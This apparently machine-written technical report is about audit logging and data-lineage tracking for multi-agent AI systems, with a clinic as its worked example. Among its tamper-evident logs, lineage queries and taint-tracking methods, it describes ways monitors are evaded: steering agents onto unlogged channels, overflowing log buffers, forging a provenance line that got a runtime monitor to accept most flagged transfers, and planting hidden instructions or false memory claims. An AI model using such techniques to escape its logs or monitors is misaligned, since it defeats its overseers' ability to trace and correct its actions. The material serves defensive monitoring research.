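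Kühlewind's (2026) *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* makes the case for a standard. It argues that system logs, tracing and authorisation tools each capture part of what happens but lack a shared way to connect the parts across organisations. It requested an IETF session that could have led to a working group, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. An IETF working group did adopt *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft on how agents prove their identity. A clinic can use the audit draft as a design guide, but it can't expect its suppliers to follow it.

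Commercial products have broader but still limited coverage. Microsoft's security software, Defender, monitors agents built with Microsoft's own tools, agents from other companies that include its Agent 365 development kit, and some agents on employees' computers. This may require the Agent 365 licence or a more expensive subscription (Scalzi, 2026, *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*). Defender does not monitor Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's own assistant, whose activity goes to a different audit system. Each managed agent gets its own directory identity, which avoids the shared-login problem.

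Defender uses both methods to collect data from agents on employees' computers, reading it through an interface from the agent's maker where one exists and inspecting the agent's network requests where none does. Scalzi lists four supported agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and warns that the feature is available only in Defender's beta channel. According to a Microsoft release note reproduced by Devicebase, cloud agents that include the development kit get detection and searchable logs, while those that connect through Microsoft's tool gateway get checks that can block a tool call before it runs.

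Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* describes a searchable table of tool calls, model calls and activity on Model Context Protocol servers. Microsoft says the audit log that feeds this table includes the user, the application, the agent's name, the prompt and any matches with sensitivity labels. Those fields could show that the scheduling agent received a prompt containing a diagnosis, but not which agent sent it. A buyer should test Microsoft's claim of "comprehensive observability" across all agent activities by having one agent delegate a harmless task to another, then checking whether the logs show both the sender and the recipient.

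### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A complete record is weak evidence if someone could have changed it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The first remedy is access control that lets only the harness write to the log, and only by adding to the end. Linux can make a file append-only in this way, but an administrator can usually switch the restriction off, so the clinic also needs a way to detect changes afterwards.

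The usual method relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 32-byte fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, while even a small change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data together, three records r₁, r₂ and r₃ give:

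h₁ = H(r₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)

The table applies this to Monday morning in the clinic, with invented four-character hashes.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 09:02 Intake agent read patient record 4471 | None | a41f |
| r₂ | 09:03 Intake agent sent a task to the scheduling agent | a41f | 7c09 |
| r₃ | 09:04 Intake agent wrote a note to memory | 7c09 | e2b8 |

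Suppose an intruder edits r₂ so that it names the reporting agent as the sender. An auditor who recalculates r₂'s hash gets, say, 51d3 instead of 7c09. The intruder could replace 7c09 with 51d3, but r₃ still refers to 7c09, so the intruder would have to update r₃ too, which would change r₃'s hash.

An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from the edited record onward, which takes little time even for a million records. The chain is useful against such an intruder only if the clinic regularly copies the latest hash, here e2b8, to somewhere the log's administrators can't change it. A rewritten chain would then end in a hash that doesn't match the copy. If someone deletes r₃, the first two records still agree with each other, but the chain ends in 7c09 instead of e2b8. The copy doesn't protect records written after it was made, so a clinic that copies the hash hourly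 could miss edits to up to an hour's records.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. It also cites a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee on forward integrity, a method in which the logger protects its records with a secret key. The logger regularly derives a new key from the old one and destroys the old one, so someone who steals the current key can't forge records from earlier periods.

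A Merkle tree solves a different problem, which is how to prove that one record belongs to a log without showing the others. It combines the hashes in pairs:

a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃)
d = H(a ‖ b)
root = H(d ‖ c)

The clinic publishes the root. If a patient's lawyer later asks for proof that r₂ was in the log, the clinic supplies r₂ and the hashes a and c, without disclosing the text of r₁ or r₃. The lawyer calculates b from r₂, then d, then the root, and compares the result with the published value. In a log of a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because it uses one hash per level of the tree and each level has about half as many hashes as the one below.

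Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that a separate service keep an append-only log of this kind and issue a receipt for each registered record. Once the clinic holds a receipt, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed or claim that it had different content. The receipt doesn't show whether the record was true, and a chain also protects false entries from being changed.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log produced by the operator's own software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew may be honest, and the pages may show any later alteration, but readers still have to trust the crew. A flight recorder is more independent because its manufacturer seals it and an outside investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding a hardware component that measures which software is running, so that an outside party can check that the expected program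 wrote the log. This reduces the trust required but doesn't eliminate it, because the expected program may still have a bug or fail to log a channel.

### Events that never reached the log

Suppose the intake agent's script uploads the visit summary at 09:05 by a route that no logger covers. The chain from r₁ to r₃ is still valid because every hash matches and the last one agrees with the outside copy. An auditor can correctly conclude that nobody altered the three records, but these checks can't reveal the missing upload because tamper evidence protects only records that exist.

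Shah and Kathrotia describe attacks that steer an agent onto an unlogged channel or overflow the log's buffer so that records go missing. They leave both attacks as open problems in their design, and they assume that the attacker can't modify the harness.

The best way to find missing records is to compare them with a second set kept by an independent party. The calendar service can log every entry it creates, whatever the harness does. If the calendar shows 214 new entries from the scheduling agent this week and the harness logged 212, two actions bypassed the harness's log or the harness failed to record them. The clinic can also compare its firewall's list of outgoing connections with the tool calls in its traces.

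The comparison works only where an independent record exists. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across every role. A clinic should therefore list the channels that have no second record. If one of them carries a flow that the clinic ranked highly, blocking the channel may be better than relying on the log.

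### What storage costs

Suppose each record takes 512 bytes, enough for the identifiers, a timestamp and several hashes, and that a long run makes 1,000 transfers.

512 bytes × 1,000 transfers ≈ 0.5 MB per run
0.5 MB × 1,000,000 runs per day ≈ 0.5 TB per day

A company that kept six months of these records would hold about 93 TB. A clinic with 200 such runs a day would hold about 19 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Most organisations therefore have no reason to leave transfers out of the basic records because of storage costs.

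Full content takes much more space than the basic records, mainly because a harness typically resends the conversation so far with every model call. If a run has 100 calls and each adds 2 KB of text, the prompts grow from 2 KB to 200 KB and total about 10 MB, or 20 times the size of the basic records. The clinic can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash, which reduces the run's content to 200 KB.

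In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and interaction between agents would face impractical costs. They recommend detailed logs for high-risk agents and lighter ones elsewhere. They cite network monitoring as a precedent, where engineers may log one packet in every thousand.

Risk tiers make sense, but random sampling of individual records works badly for tracing data. If a flow can be reconstructed only from four records and the clinic keeps half of all records at random, all four survive only one time in sixteen. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of shared memory in which blocking the measured leakage required recording 75% to 90% of the lineage. If the clinic has to save space, it should drop content before it drops links. It could keep the small record of every transfer,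 hold all content for two weeks, and after that keep only the content of flagged runs and the flows it ranked highest. If a leak is discovered in the third week, however, only hashes may remain.

### The log as a sensitive store

A log of full messages can itself leak the diagnosis. It also combines data that the clinic's policy keeps apart, so one engineer with access to the log might see more than any of the three agents does. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the records may reveal the user's intentions and the agent's reasoning.

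Shah and Kathrotia recommend separating the records from the content. The hash chain holds identifiers and fingerprints, while the full text goes into an encrypted or access-controlled store. The engineer on call can then trace a data flow without reading patient information, and a privacy officer can open the text when an alert justifies it. The clinic should also log each access to the text.

Ordinary hashes don't hide short or predictable values. There are only tens of thousands of standard diagnosis codes, so anyone with the log could hash them all in less than a second and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so someone without the key can't test guesses. The same value still gives the same hash, which lets the clinic recognise an exact copy in another channel. However, it also lets a reader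 of the log see that two patients share a value, even without knowing what it is. And the hashes won't match if an agent rewords the diagnosis.

Commercial logs need the same scrutiny. Scalzi recommends turning on Defender's collection of prompt excerpts, which investigators need, but is clearly cautious in repeating Microsoft's assurance that it redacts sensitive information. A clinic could test the redaction with an invented patient record before sending real ones.

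### Retention periods and deletion

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider that develops a system and the organisation that uses it to keep any of these logs that they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't prescribe trace identifiers or hash chains.

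These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only books follow-up visits probably falls outside the rules. But the list includes emergency patient triage, so a clinic whose agents rank emergency patients should take legal advice.

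The General Data Protection Regulation, however, bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Exceptions include data that the organisation must keep by law. A clinic with no legal duty to keep patient 4471's details may have to erase them from its log, but removing a record would break the hash chain.

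Separating records from content also helps when the clinic has to erase a patient's data. The clinic can encrypt each patient's text with a different key and build the chain from the encrypted version. If it then destroys a patient's key, nobody can read that patient's text, but every hash still matches. The clinic should also use a separate key for each patient when it makes keyed hashes of their details, and destroy that key too. Whether this counts as erasure is a legal question, because the remaining times and identifiers might still point to a person. For the same reason, the clinic shouldn't put anything about an individual patient on a blockchain, where it could never remove it.

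With a fixed deletion date, the clinic can also lose evidence it still needs. If it deletes Monday's conversation after six months but keeps the intake agent's memory note for two years, nobody can check the note against its source after the conversation is gone. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original text for as long as any memory entry depends on it, so the clinic has to set deletion dates for the log and the memory store together.

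## What each record must contain to reveal a data flow

The contents of each record determine whether a well-protected log can reveal that a diagnosis went from one agent to another. Shah and Kathrotia propose a format in which the harness writes a record every time it moves data from one place to another. They call each such move a state transfer.

An agent's data sits in four places. The working context is the text the model receives on its next call. The session history is the full transcript of a run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Long-term memory lasts from one run to the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files and calendars. The log has to be kept separate from all four, in a place where the agent can't write.

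### The eight transfers

In the table, a segment is a piece of text that the harness labels as one unit, such as a tool result or a message.

| Transfer | What crosses | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the working context | A referral letter contains hidden instructions and the model follows them | The call that produced the result, and each segment's source, labels and hash |
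| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories enter the prompt | The prompt contains a rule against sharing diagnoses, but no code enforces it | Hashes of everything loaded, the control behind each rule, and the decision to admit each memory |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns in the context | The summary drops a user's instruction | Which identifiers and instructions survived, and where the full transcript is |
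| Memory write | Text from the session enters long-term memory | The agent stores a planted or unchecked claim | Source segments with their hashes and labels, the writer, and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | Several memory entries become one | The new entry loses its source or keeps an outdated fact | The source entries, how far to trust the result, and which entries it replaces |
| Action | A tool call changes the environment | The agent emails a diagnosis without permission | The tool, its arguments, the origin and labels of its inputs, and the approval it relied on |
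| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state after a failed step | Some data from the abandoned step remains | Identifiers of every restored copy, and any effects that nobody can undo |
| Delegation | A task, data and permissions pass to another agent, and a result returns | The message contains the whole patient record | The task, the origin and labels of the data, the permissions passed, and the result |

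Compaction and rollback are easy to overlook because they seem like routine maintenance. Suppose the receptionist tells the intake agent not to mention the diagnosis to the insurer. Forty steps later, the context is full and the harness compacts it into a summary that omits the instruction. The agent then puts the diagnosis in an insurance query, and no one could tell why from a log of tool calls alone. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. They suggest that the harness extract these constraints before the agent reads anything untrusted, store them separately, and check each new summary against the list. Code can check that a patient number is still there, but checking whether a reworded instruction has kept its meaning takes a model.

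Rollback can fail on the model's server, which may cache its intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. If the harness abandons a step, it can restore the files and the transcript while the cache still holds data from that step. In another cited study, leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. The text was no longer in the prompt, so a log of prompts would show nothing wrong. The harness should record the cache's identifier, or record that the model's supplier doesn't reveal it.

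### The common record format

Shah and Kathrotia use one record format with six groups of fields for all eight transfers. The last column shows the values for the message that the intake agent sends at 09:03 on Monday.

| Group | Contents | The clinic's record |
|---|---|---|
| i. Event | Type of transfer, step, session, time, hash of the previous record | Delegation, step 4, session 17, 09:03, a41f |
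| ii. Authority | Who acted, for whom, under which permission or approval, and how often that approval has served | Intake agent, for the receptionist; calendar access for 30 minutes; not yet used |
| iii. Inputs | Identifiers, hashes and labels of the segments that went in | s1 (contact details), s2 (diagnosis) |
| iv. Outputs | Identifiers, hashes and labels of the segments that came out, with pointers to any full text in the separate store | s3 (diagnosis), hash 9d20 |
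| v. Checks | Which checks ran, their results, whether code or a model made them, and the user's constraints in force | Permissions within the intake agent's own: passed, by code |
| vi. State | For actions and rollbacks, identifiers of the saved environment, transcript, memory and server cache | Empty |

The count of uses in group ii matters because agents retry actions. If the scheduling agent crashes after booking a visit and restarts, it could use the same approval to book a second visit.

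Group v separates code from models because hidden instructions in a summary could influence a model that reads it to check it, but not code that only compares two hashes. Shah and Kathrotia recommend logging the checking model's prompt and output so that an auditor can review its decision.

### Four records and a query

The input and output fields connect separate events into a lineage graph. When one record's output is another's input, both contain the same segment identifier, which links them. A matching hash shows that the text didn't change in between, and the label shows why the flow matters.

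Four records cover the diagnosis's route from the patient database to the calendar.

| Record | Time | Transfer | Agent that received the output | Inputs | Outputs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Observation | Intake | Database record 4471 | s1 (contact details), s2 (diagnosis) |
| 2 | 09:03 | Delegation | Scheduling | s1, s2 | s3 (diagnosis) |
| 3 | 09:03 | Context assembly | Scheduling | s3, booking rules | s4 (diagnosis) |
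| 4 | 09:05 | Action | Calendar | s4 | s5 (diagnosis) |

To find everywhere the diagnosis could have gone, the clinic starts from s2 and repeatedly collects the outputs of any record that took in a segment already on the list. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the search looks like this:

```
WITH RECURSIVE reached(segment) AS (
    SELECT 's2'
  UNION
    SELECT outputs.segment
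    FROM reached
    JOIN inputs  ON inputs.segment = reached.segment
    JOIN outputs ON outputs.record = inputs.record
)
SELECT records.time, records.transfer, records.recipient
FROM reached
JOIN outputs ON outputs.segment = reached.segment
JOIN records ON records.id = outputs.record
ORDER BY records.time;
```

The query returns all four records. Record 2 conflicts with the clinic's flow policy, which doesn't allow the scheduling agent to receive a diagnosis. An investigator who starts from a suspicious calendar entry can run the same search in reverse, from s5 back to the database.

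In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure with four steps: find an entry point, trace backward to the source, trace forward to the effects, and judge the path by its labels and permissions. They built a graph of this kind for the agent platform OpenClaw and used it to reconstruct four staged attacks, including one that spread between agents. The graph also contains the agent's goals, reasoning and decisions. These deserve less weight because they are self-declared, the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues rate as weakest in their survey of provenance.

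The query finds only possible flows, because the harness records that s2 was in the context when the model wrote s3, but not whether s3 draws on s2. Wang and colleagues distinguish three relations. "Use" means that a step took something in, "generate" means that it produced something, and "derive" means that one item's content is a transformation of another's. A harness can log use and generation directly. To establish derivation, the investigator follows the pointer in record 2 and reads the message. The diagnosis leaked if the message is "follow-up for epilepsy, 60 minutes", but not if it is only "60 minutes", and the graph is the same in both cases.

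### The same log without lineage

If the records lacked groups iii and iv, and the intake agent had also read two other patients' records in the same session, the auditor would still have the times, agents and permissions. The trace identifiers described earlier would still show that the intake agent's request led to the calendar entry.

| Question | With lineage | Without lineage |
|---|---|---|
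| Could patient 4471's diagnosis have shaped the message? | Yes, s2 was an input | Perhaps, but so could two other patients' data |
| Did the scheduling agent receive the text that the intake agent sent? | Yes, the hashes match | The log can't show this |
| Which calendar entries need checking? | s5 | Everything the scheduling agent wrote after 09:03 |
| What did the message say? | The pointer leads to the text | The log doesn't show where the text is, or whether anyone kept it |

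Searching the calendar for "epilepsy" might turn up the entry, but it wouldn't show which patient's record the word came from.

Lineage is even more useful when the stored text contains nothing sensitive. Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, give the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 high-value customers and saves the list in shared memory. The list contains no incomes, so a check on its content passes. A marketing agent with no right to see incomes can then retrieve a list that depends on them. Their remedy is to store with each result a the set of database columns C₁, C₂ and so on that each step of the calculation read. Where S is the set of all sensitive columns and P is the set that the requester may see, the memory store releases the result only if:

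(C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …) ∩ S ⊆ P

The clinic's reporting agent might request a saved count of long appointments that someone calculated from diagnoses. The left side of the rule is then {diagnosis}, which isn't in the agent's P, so the store denies the request.

In their experiments, a memory store that checked only content leaked restricted data between departments at rates of 18.8% to 25.5%. The lineage rule reduced that to zero while preserving about 82% of the reuse that shared memory is meant to allow. They acknowledge that the zero follows from how the rule is defined, provided the lineage is complete. Their software can't fully trace some common database features, such as stored procedures, and the leakage stopped only once 75% to 90% of the lineage was recorded. They therefore treat a result with missing lineage as if it depended on every sensitive column. The clinic should do the same with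 any segment whose inputs are unknown.

### Why the harness has to write the record

An agent's own list of its sources is weak evidence, and an attacker can forge a claim of origin, as described earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such a forgery on replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. In the banking tasks, the paper's monitor flagged any transfer to a payee who hadn't already appeared in the account data. After one line naming the attacker's account was added, formatted like account data, the monitor accepted 94.0% of the 403 transfers it had flagged. In a set of office tasks, the same method got 99.0% of 203 flagged emails accepted.

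Changing the rule to trust only names from lookups the agent had actually made stopped the trick completely, without reducing detection or adding false alarms. But the rule can't help if the attacker controls the lookup tool.

On ordinary runs, the weak and strong rules gave identical results. A clinic that tests its log only with honest data could therefore install the weak rule without noticing. To apply the strong rule in the clinic's record 1, the harness should write the identifier of the database call next to s1 and s2, rather than copy a line in the result that names the database as its source.

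### The evaluation

Shah and Kathrotia wrote harness software that produces these records and tested it on 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless, though they included approved privileged actions, compactions and rollbacks that a crude detector might flag. The other 120 contained planted faults, 20 from each of six families:

- hidden instructions in a tool result, with a forged claim of origin
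- a compaction that dropped a user's constraint
- a merged memory entry that claimed more authority than its source had
- an approval that an agent used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left data in the model server's cache
- a delegation that broke the rules on permissions or untrusted data.

They compared their records with OpenTelemetry's standard spans for AI agents and with a plain log of tool calls. Recall is the share of faulty runs each method flagged, and the last column shows how often it also identified the exact step where the fault began. For the three versions with fields removed, they reported only the last column.

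| Records | Recall | False-positive rate | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code and a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| The same, without lineage (iii, iv) | – | – | 48.3% |
| The same, without authority and state (ii, vi) | – | – | 65.0% |
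| The same, without rewriting details (v) | – | – | 83.3% |

The standard spans did badly on both measures. They led to 70 alerts, 42 of them about harmless runs, mainly because the spans didn't record approvals, so an approved action looked like an unapproved one. The new checks were also fast, with median times of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction.

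However, the test is weak evidence of how well the design would work in a real clinic. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and also designed the fields that reveal them. The two baselines were bound to do worse, since neither contains the fields that most of the faults require. The tool-call log caught 20 faulty runs, the number in one family of faults.

The results with fields removed support the same conclusion. The full system located 118 faults. It missed 60 of them without lineage, 40 without authority and state, and 18 without the rewriting details. These losses add up to 118, as they would if each fault depended on only one group of fields. They also match the fault families, with the 60 corresponding to three families of 20, the 40 to two families of 20, and the 18 to all but two of the 20 compaction faults. So the 48.3% probably means that half the planted faults were of a kind that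 only lineage reveals, not that lineage matters for half of all real failures.

The code-only version of the new system missed ten runs. In each, a summary had lost a constraint through paraphrasing but kept every identifier that code could look for. Adding a model caught eight of the ten. These ten runs were the only part of the test that involved judging meaning rather than comparing fields, and they are too few to give a reliable rate.

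The 120 harmless runs produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be about 2.5%, which would mean five false alarms a day at a clinic with 200 daily runs. Shah and Kathrotia also haven't yet tested the design on live agents in production.

Kekatos and colleagues offer some support from AgentDojo runs that other researchers had recorded. They applied five general rules to these runs, such as "a payment needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs, because none of the 6,899 runs contained a recorded approval. This false-alarm rate is close to the 35.0% for standard spans and has the same cause. On the banking tasks, recording who the payee was and whether the account data already listed them cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The banking false-alarm rates come from only 25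 harmless runs, but across all the models in the benchmark, the change removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs and added none.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, a source, a trust level and an approval identifier. This supports much of Shah and Kathrotia's format, though not the parts about compaction and server caches, which Kekatos and colleagues didn't test. They also found that a log can include a field but have nothing to record in it. Users in AgentDojo send one message at the start, so they never get to approve anything. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service where agents must ask before making changes, 52.5% of runs contained an approval before the change. If the clinic's receptionist never gets to confirm a booking, its approval field will also stay empty.

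Shah and Kathrotia suggest building the system in stages, first recording actions and approvals, then adding labels and lineage, then compaction and consolidation, and finally rollback. It seems better for the clinic to start with labels and lineage, since its main worry is where diagnoses go.

### Label creep

In the clinic's four records, every segment after s2 has the label "diagnosis", whether or not it mentions one. The harness can't detect which inputs the model used, so it has to treat them all as used. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, states the usual rule that an output gets the strictest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among its inputs.

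The cautious rule can cause label creep, in which labels spread to more and more data until they no longer distinguish anything. If the harness compacts 20 turns into one summary and one of those turns quoted a web page, the whole summary counts as untrusted, including the receptionist's own instructions. If each turn had a 5% chance of containing something untrusted, 64% of summaries of 20 turns would be labeled untrusted (1 − 0.95²⁰).

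Confidentiality labels creep in the same way. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe labels that list who may read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. If the intake and scheduling agents may read a phone number, but only the intake agent and a nurse may read the diagnosis, then only the intake agent may read a note that draws on both. A few more merges can remove every remaining reader from the list.

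The *SPA* design also labels any step that the agent takes because of sensitive data. The booking for the EEG room would get the diagnosis label, even though a text search wouldn't find the diagnosis in it. But since diagnoses are supposed to affect bookings, the label could end up on most of the clinic's calendar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, where every piece of data has every label and a monitor that raised an alert for each label would be useless.

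For a single model call, the cautious rule is usually right. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in more than 2,000 groups of open-source programs and found that only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. But the errors accumulate over successive calls. If a label had an independent 87% chance of being justified at each step, it would be justified only about half the time after five steps (0.87⁵).

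### Reducing label creep

The simplest remedy is to avoid mixing trusted and untrusted data. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness summarise trusted and untrusted turns separately, or replace old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them. The harness could also track the source of each claim in a summary, which is more precise but more work.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, keeps sensitive text out of the agent's context by storing a tool result under a variable name and giving the model only the name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the software fills in the real content. When the agent needs information from the hidden text, a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a fixed format. In the clinic, the intake agent would receive only "diagnosis_1", and the second model would return either 30 or 60 minutes. On the AgentDojo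 benchmark with security rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With suitable rules, it also stopped every attack in the benchmark.

The way agents are connected also affects how far sensitivity labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in teams of 5 to 20 agents, without running any real models. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran with a sensitive label. With five agents and a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points over the best possible layout, because the coordinator picked up every label that passed through it. Letting all the agents contact one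 another directly avoided the increase, but it creates more channels to log, with 10 links among five agents and 190 among 20.

Gregory and colleagues found that limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced label creep in every layout they tried. The clinic could easily do this by letting only the intake agent query the patient database. But labels kept spreading even in the best layout, so the researchers conclude that design alone can't solve the problem.

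Another approach is to estimate which inputs the model used and drop the labels of the rest. Sightline does this by examining the model's attention, which determines how much the model draws on each piece of earlier text. A model can read text without using it, so Xu and colleagues trained the system on labelled examples to distinguish reading from use. In a test on 120 steps by an AgentDojo agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real flows, averaged over runs. A rule that blocked actions based on untrusted data stopped all 34 attempted attack actions. The software needs access to a model's internals, but an open model can be used in place of a closed one with about the same accuracy.

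The 3.9% miss rate is worrying when the label is "diagnosis", because each miss is a leak that the monitor no longer looks for. The method's statistical guarantee also assumes that new calls resemble the ones Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold, and an attacker would have good reason to make them different.

Finally, someone can decide that a piece of data no longer needs its label, which is called declassification. The clinic could have a written rule that "needs 60 minutes" isn't a diagnosis, even though it comes from one. Cases that no rule covers need a judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a separate checker that answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", since an explanation could reveal the protected data.

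A log can store two labels, even though a system that blocks actions has to use one. The clinic could keep the cautious label for investigations and use a narrower one, from Sightline or a declassification rule, to decide when to raise an alert. If the narrower label is wrong, the flow is still in the log.

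## Following data after a model has reworded it

The cautious label shows everywhere the diagnosis could have gone, but not whether the text in any of those places mentions it. To find out, a monitor has to compare the texts. The diagnosis can also affect a decision without appearing in the text, and to detect that, the monitor has to test whether the agent would have acted differently without it.

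### Why ordinary taint tracking fails

Taint tracking is the standard way to follow data through an ordinary program. The tracker marks data from a chosen source as tainted and follows it from one instruction to the next. If the program runs `comment = name + diagnosis` and `diagnosis` is tainted, the tracker marks `comment` as tainted too. This works because the code specifies exactly which values each instruction reads.

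A call to a language model has no program instructions that a tracker can follow from input to output, because the model's weights transform the prompt into new text. The tracker can cautiously assume that every input reached the output. Xu and colleagues also describe the opposite fallback, which assumes that no input did and so misses every flow. Looking inside the model doesn't show which inputs mattered, because the model draws on every input at least slightly, and an input it draws on only slightly can still determine the output.

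Searching for the original words catches few leaks. On AgentLeak's test segments, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that searching for canaries alone caught only 8% of leaks.

Cai and colleagues give formal definitions of copying and influence, the two kinds of propagation a tracker should look for instead. They treat a run as a series of steps, each with a tool, its arguments and its result. For a source at step i and a sink at a later step j:

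- **Explicit propagation:** part of resultᵢ appears in argumentsⱼ, either word for word or in a form that preserves its meaning.
- **Implicit propagation:** no part of resultᵢ appears in argumentsⱼ, but replacing resultᵢ with neutral text would change those arguments or stop the agent from calling toolⱼ.

Rewording the diagnosis as "seizure disorder" is explicit propagation, and booking the EEG room because of it is implicit propagation. Taken literally, the definition of implicit propagation is too broad, because a model can word the same email differently on two identical runs. A practical test has to measure whether removing the source changes the action more than random variation between runs does.

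### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, the Microsoft system that hides tool results behind variable names, doesn't need to recognise reworded text. Its labels work in four steps:

1. A tool returns data with a label attached.
2. When the model reads the data, the label of its whole context becomes at least as strict.
3. Everything the model then outputs, including its choice of tool, inherits the context's label.
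4. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy.

This cautious rule causes label creep, but it handles paraphrase well. If the scheduling agent reads the diagnosis and writes "seizure disorder" in a comment, the comment gets the diagnosis label. It would get the same label if it were written in French, because no step depends on the wording.

Costa and colleagues give two example policies. One allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments have trusted labels. The other allows data into a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

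The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's pattern of tool calls. If the intake agent contacts the neurology department only for certain patients, someone who sees those calls can guess a diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block most useful work once an agent has read anything secret.

Even without that protection, the policies block many harmless tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a basic agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them. On Slack tasks, its completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. With checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, because it hides text in variables and so the context's label rises less often. A clinic could record violations instead of blocking them, but many of its alerts would then concern harmless work.

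Data also has to keep the label of its original source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a coding assistant with a false claim that a project had "migrated to MongoDB". The assistant rejected the claim when it came from the web with a low-trust label. When the same claim came through a trusted tool and took on its label, the attack always succeeded. Keeping the original web label brought the success rate back to zero. Similarly, if the clinic's calendar returns text from a referral letter, the text should keep the letter's label.

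Like Sightline, *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced an answer, but it also has the model write the answer again from those inputs alone. If the diagnosis isn't among them, the new answer can't copy it.

### NeuroTaint's provenance graph

Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint examines the log after the agents have run. A policy file lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. The sinks that Cai and colleagues catalogue don't include messages between agents, so the clinic would have to add its delegation function as a sink for NeuroTaint to check the intake agent's request to the scheduling agent.

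NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments, its session and the taint labels it carries. Each edge records which label passed between two calls, the detection method and the level of confidence. A label contains an identifier, the data's source and a confidence score from 0 to 1. NeuroTaint stores the labels with each memory entry and restores them when an agent retrieves the entry, so the graph can connect separate sessions.

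Like the lineage query described earlier, the graph shows only which sources could have reached a sink. NeuroTaint then compares the source text with each sink call's arguments in up to four ways, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

### Four text comparisons

**Canary match.** NeuroTaint adds a unique string κ to the text that a source returns. The score is 1 if κ appears in the sink's arguments and 0 otherwise. A match is strong evidence of copying, since the string appears nowhere else. But an agent that rewords the text, for example by writing "seizure disorder", has no reason to include κ. A summary that cuts off the end of a document would also remove a canary placed there, although Cai and colleagues claim that the canary survives.

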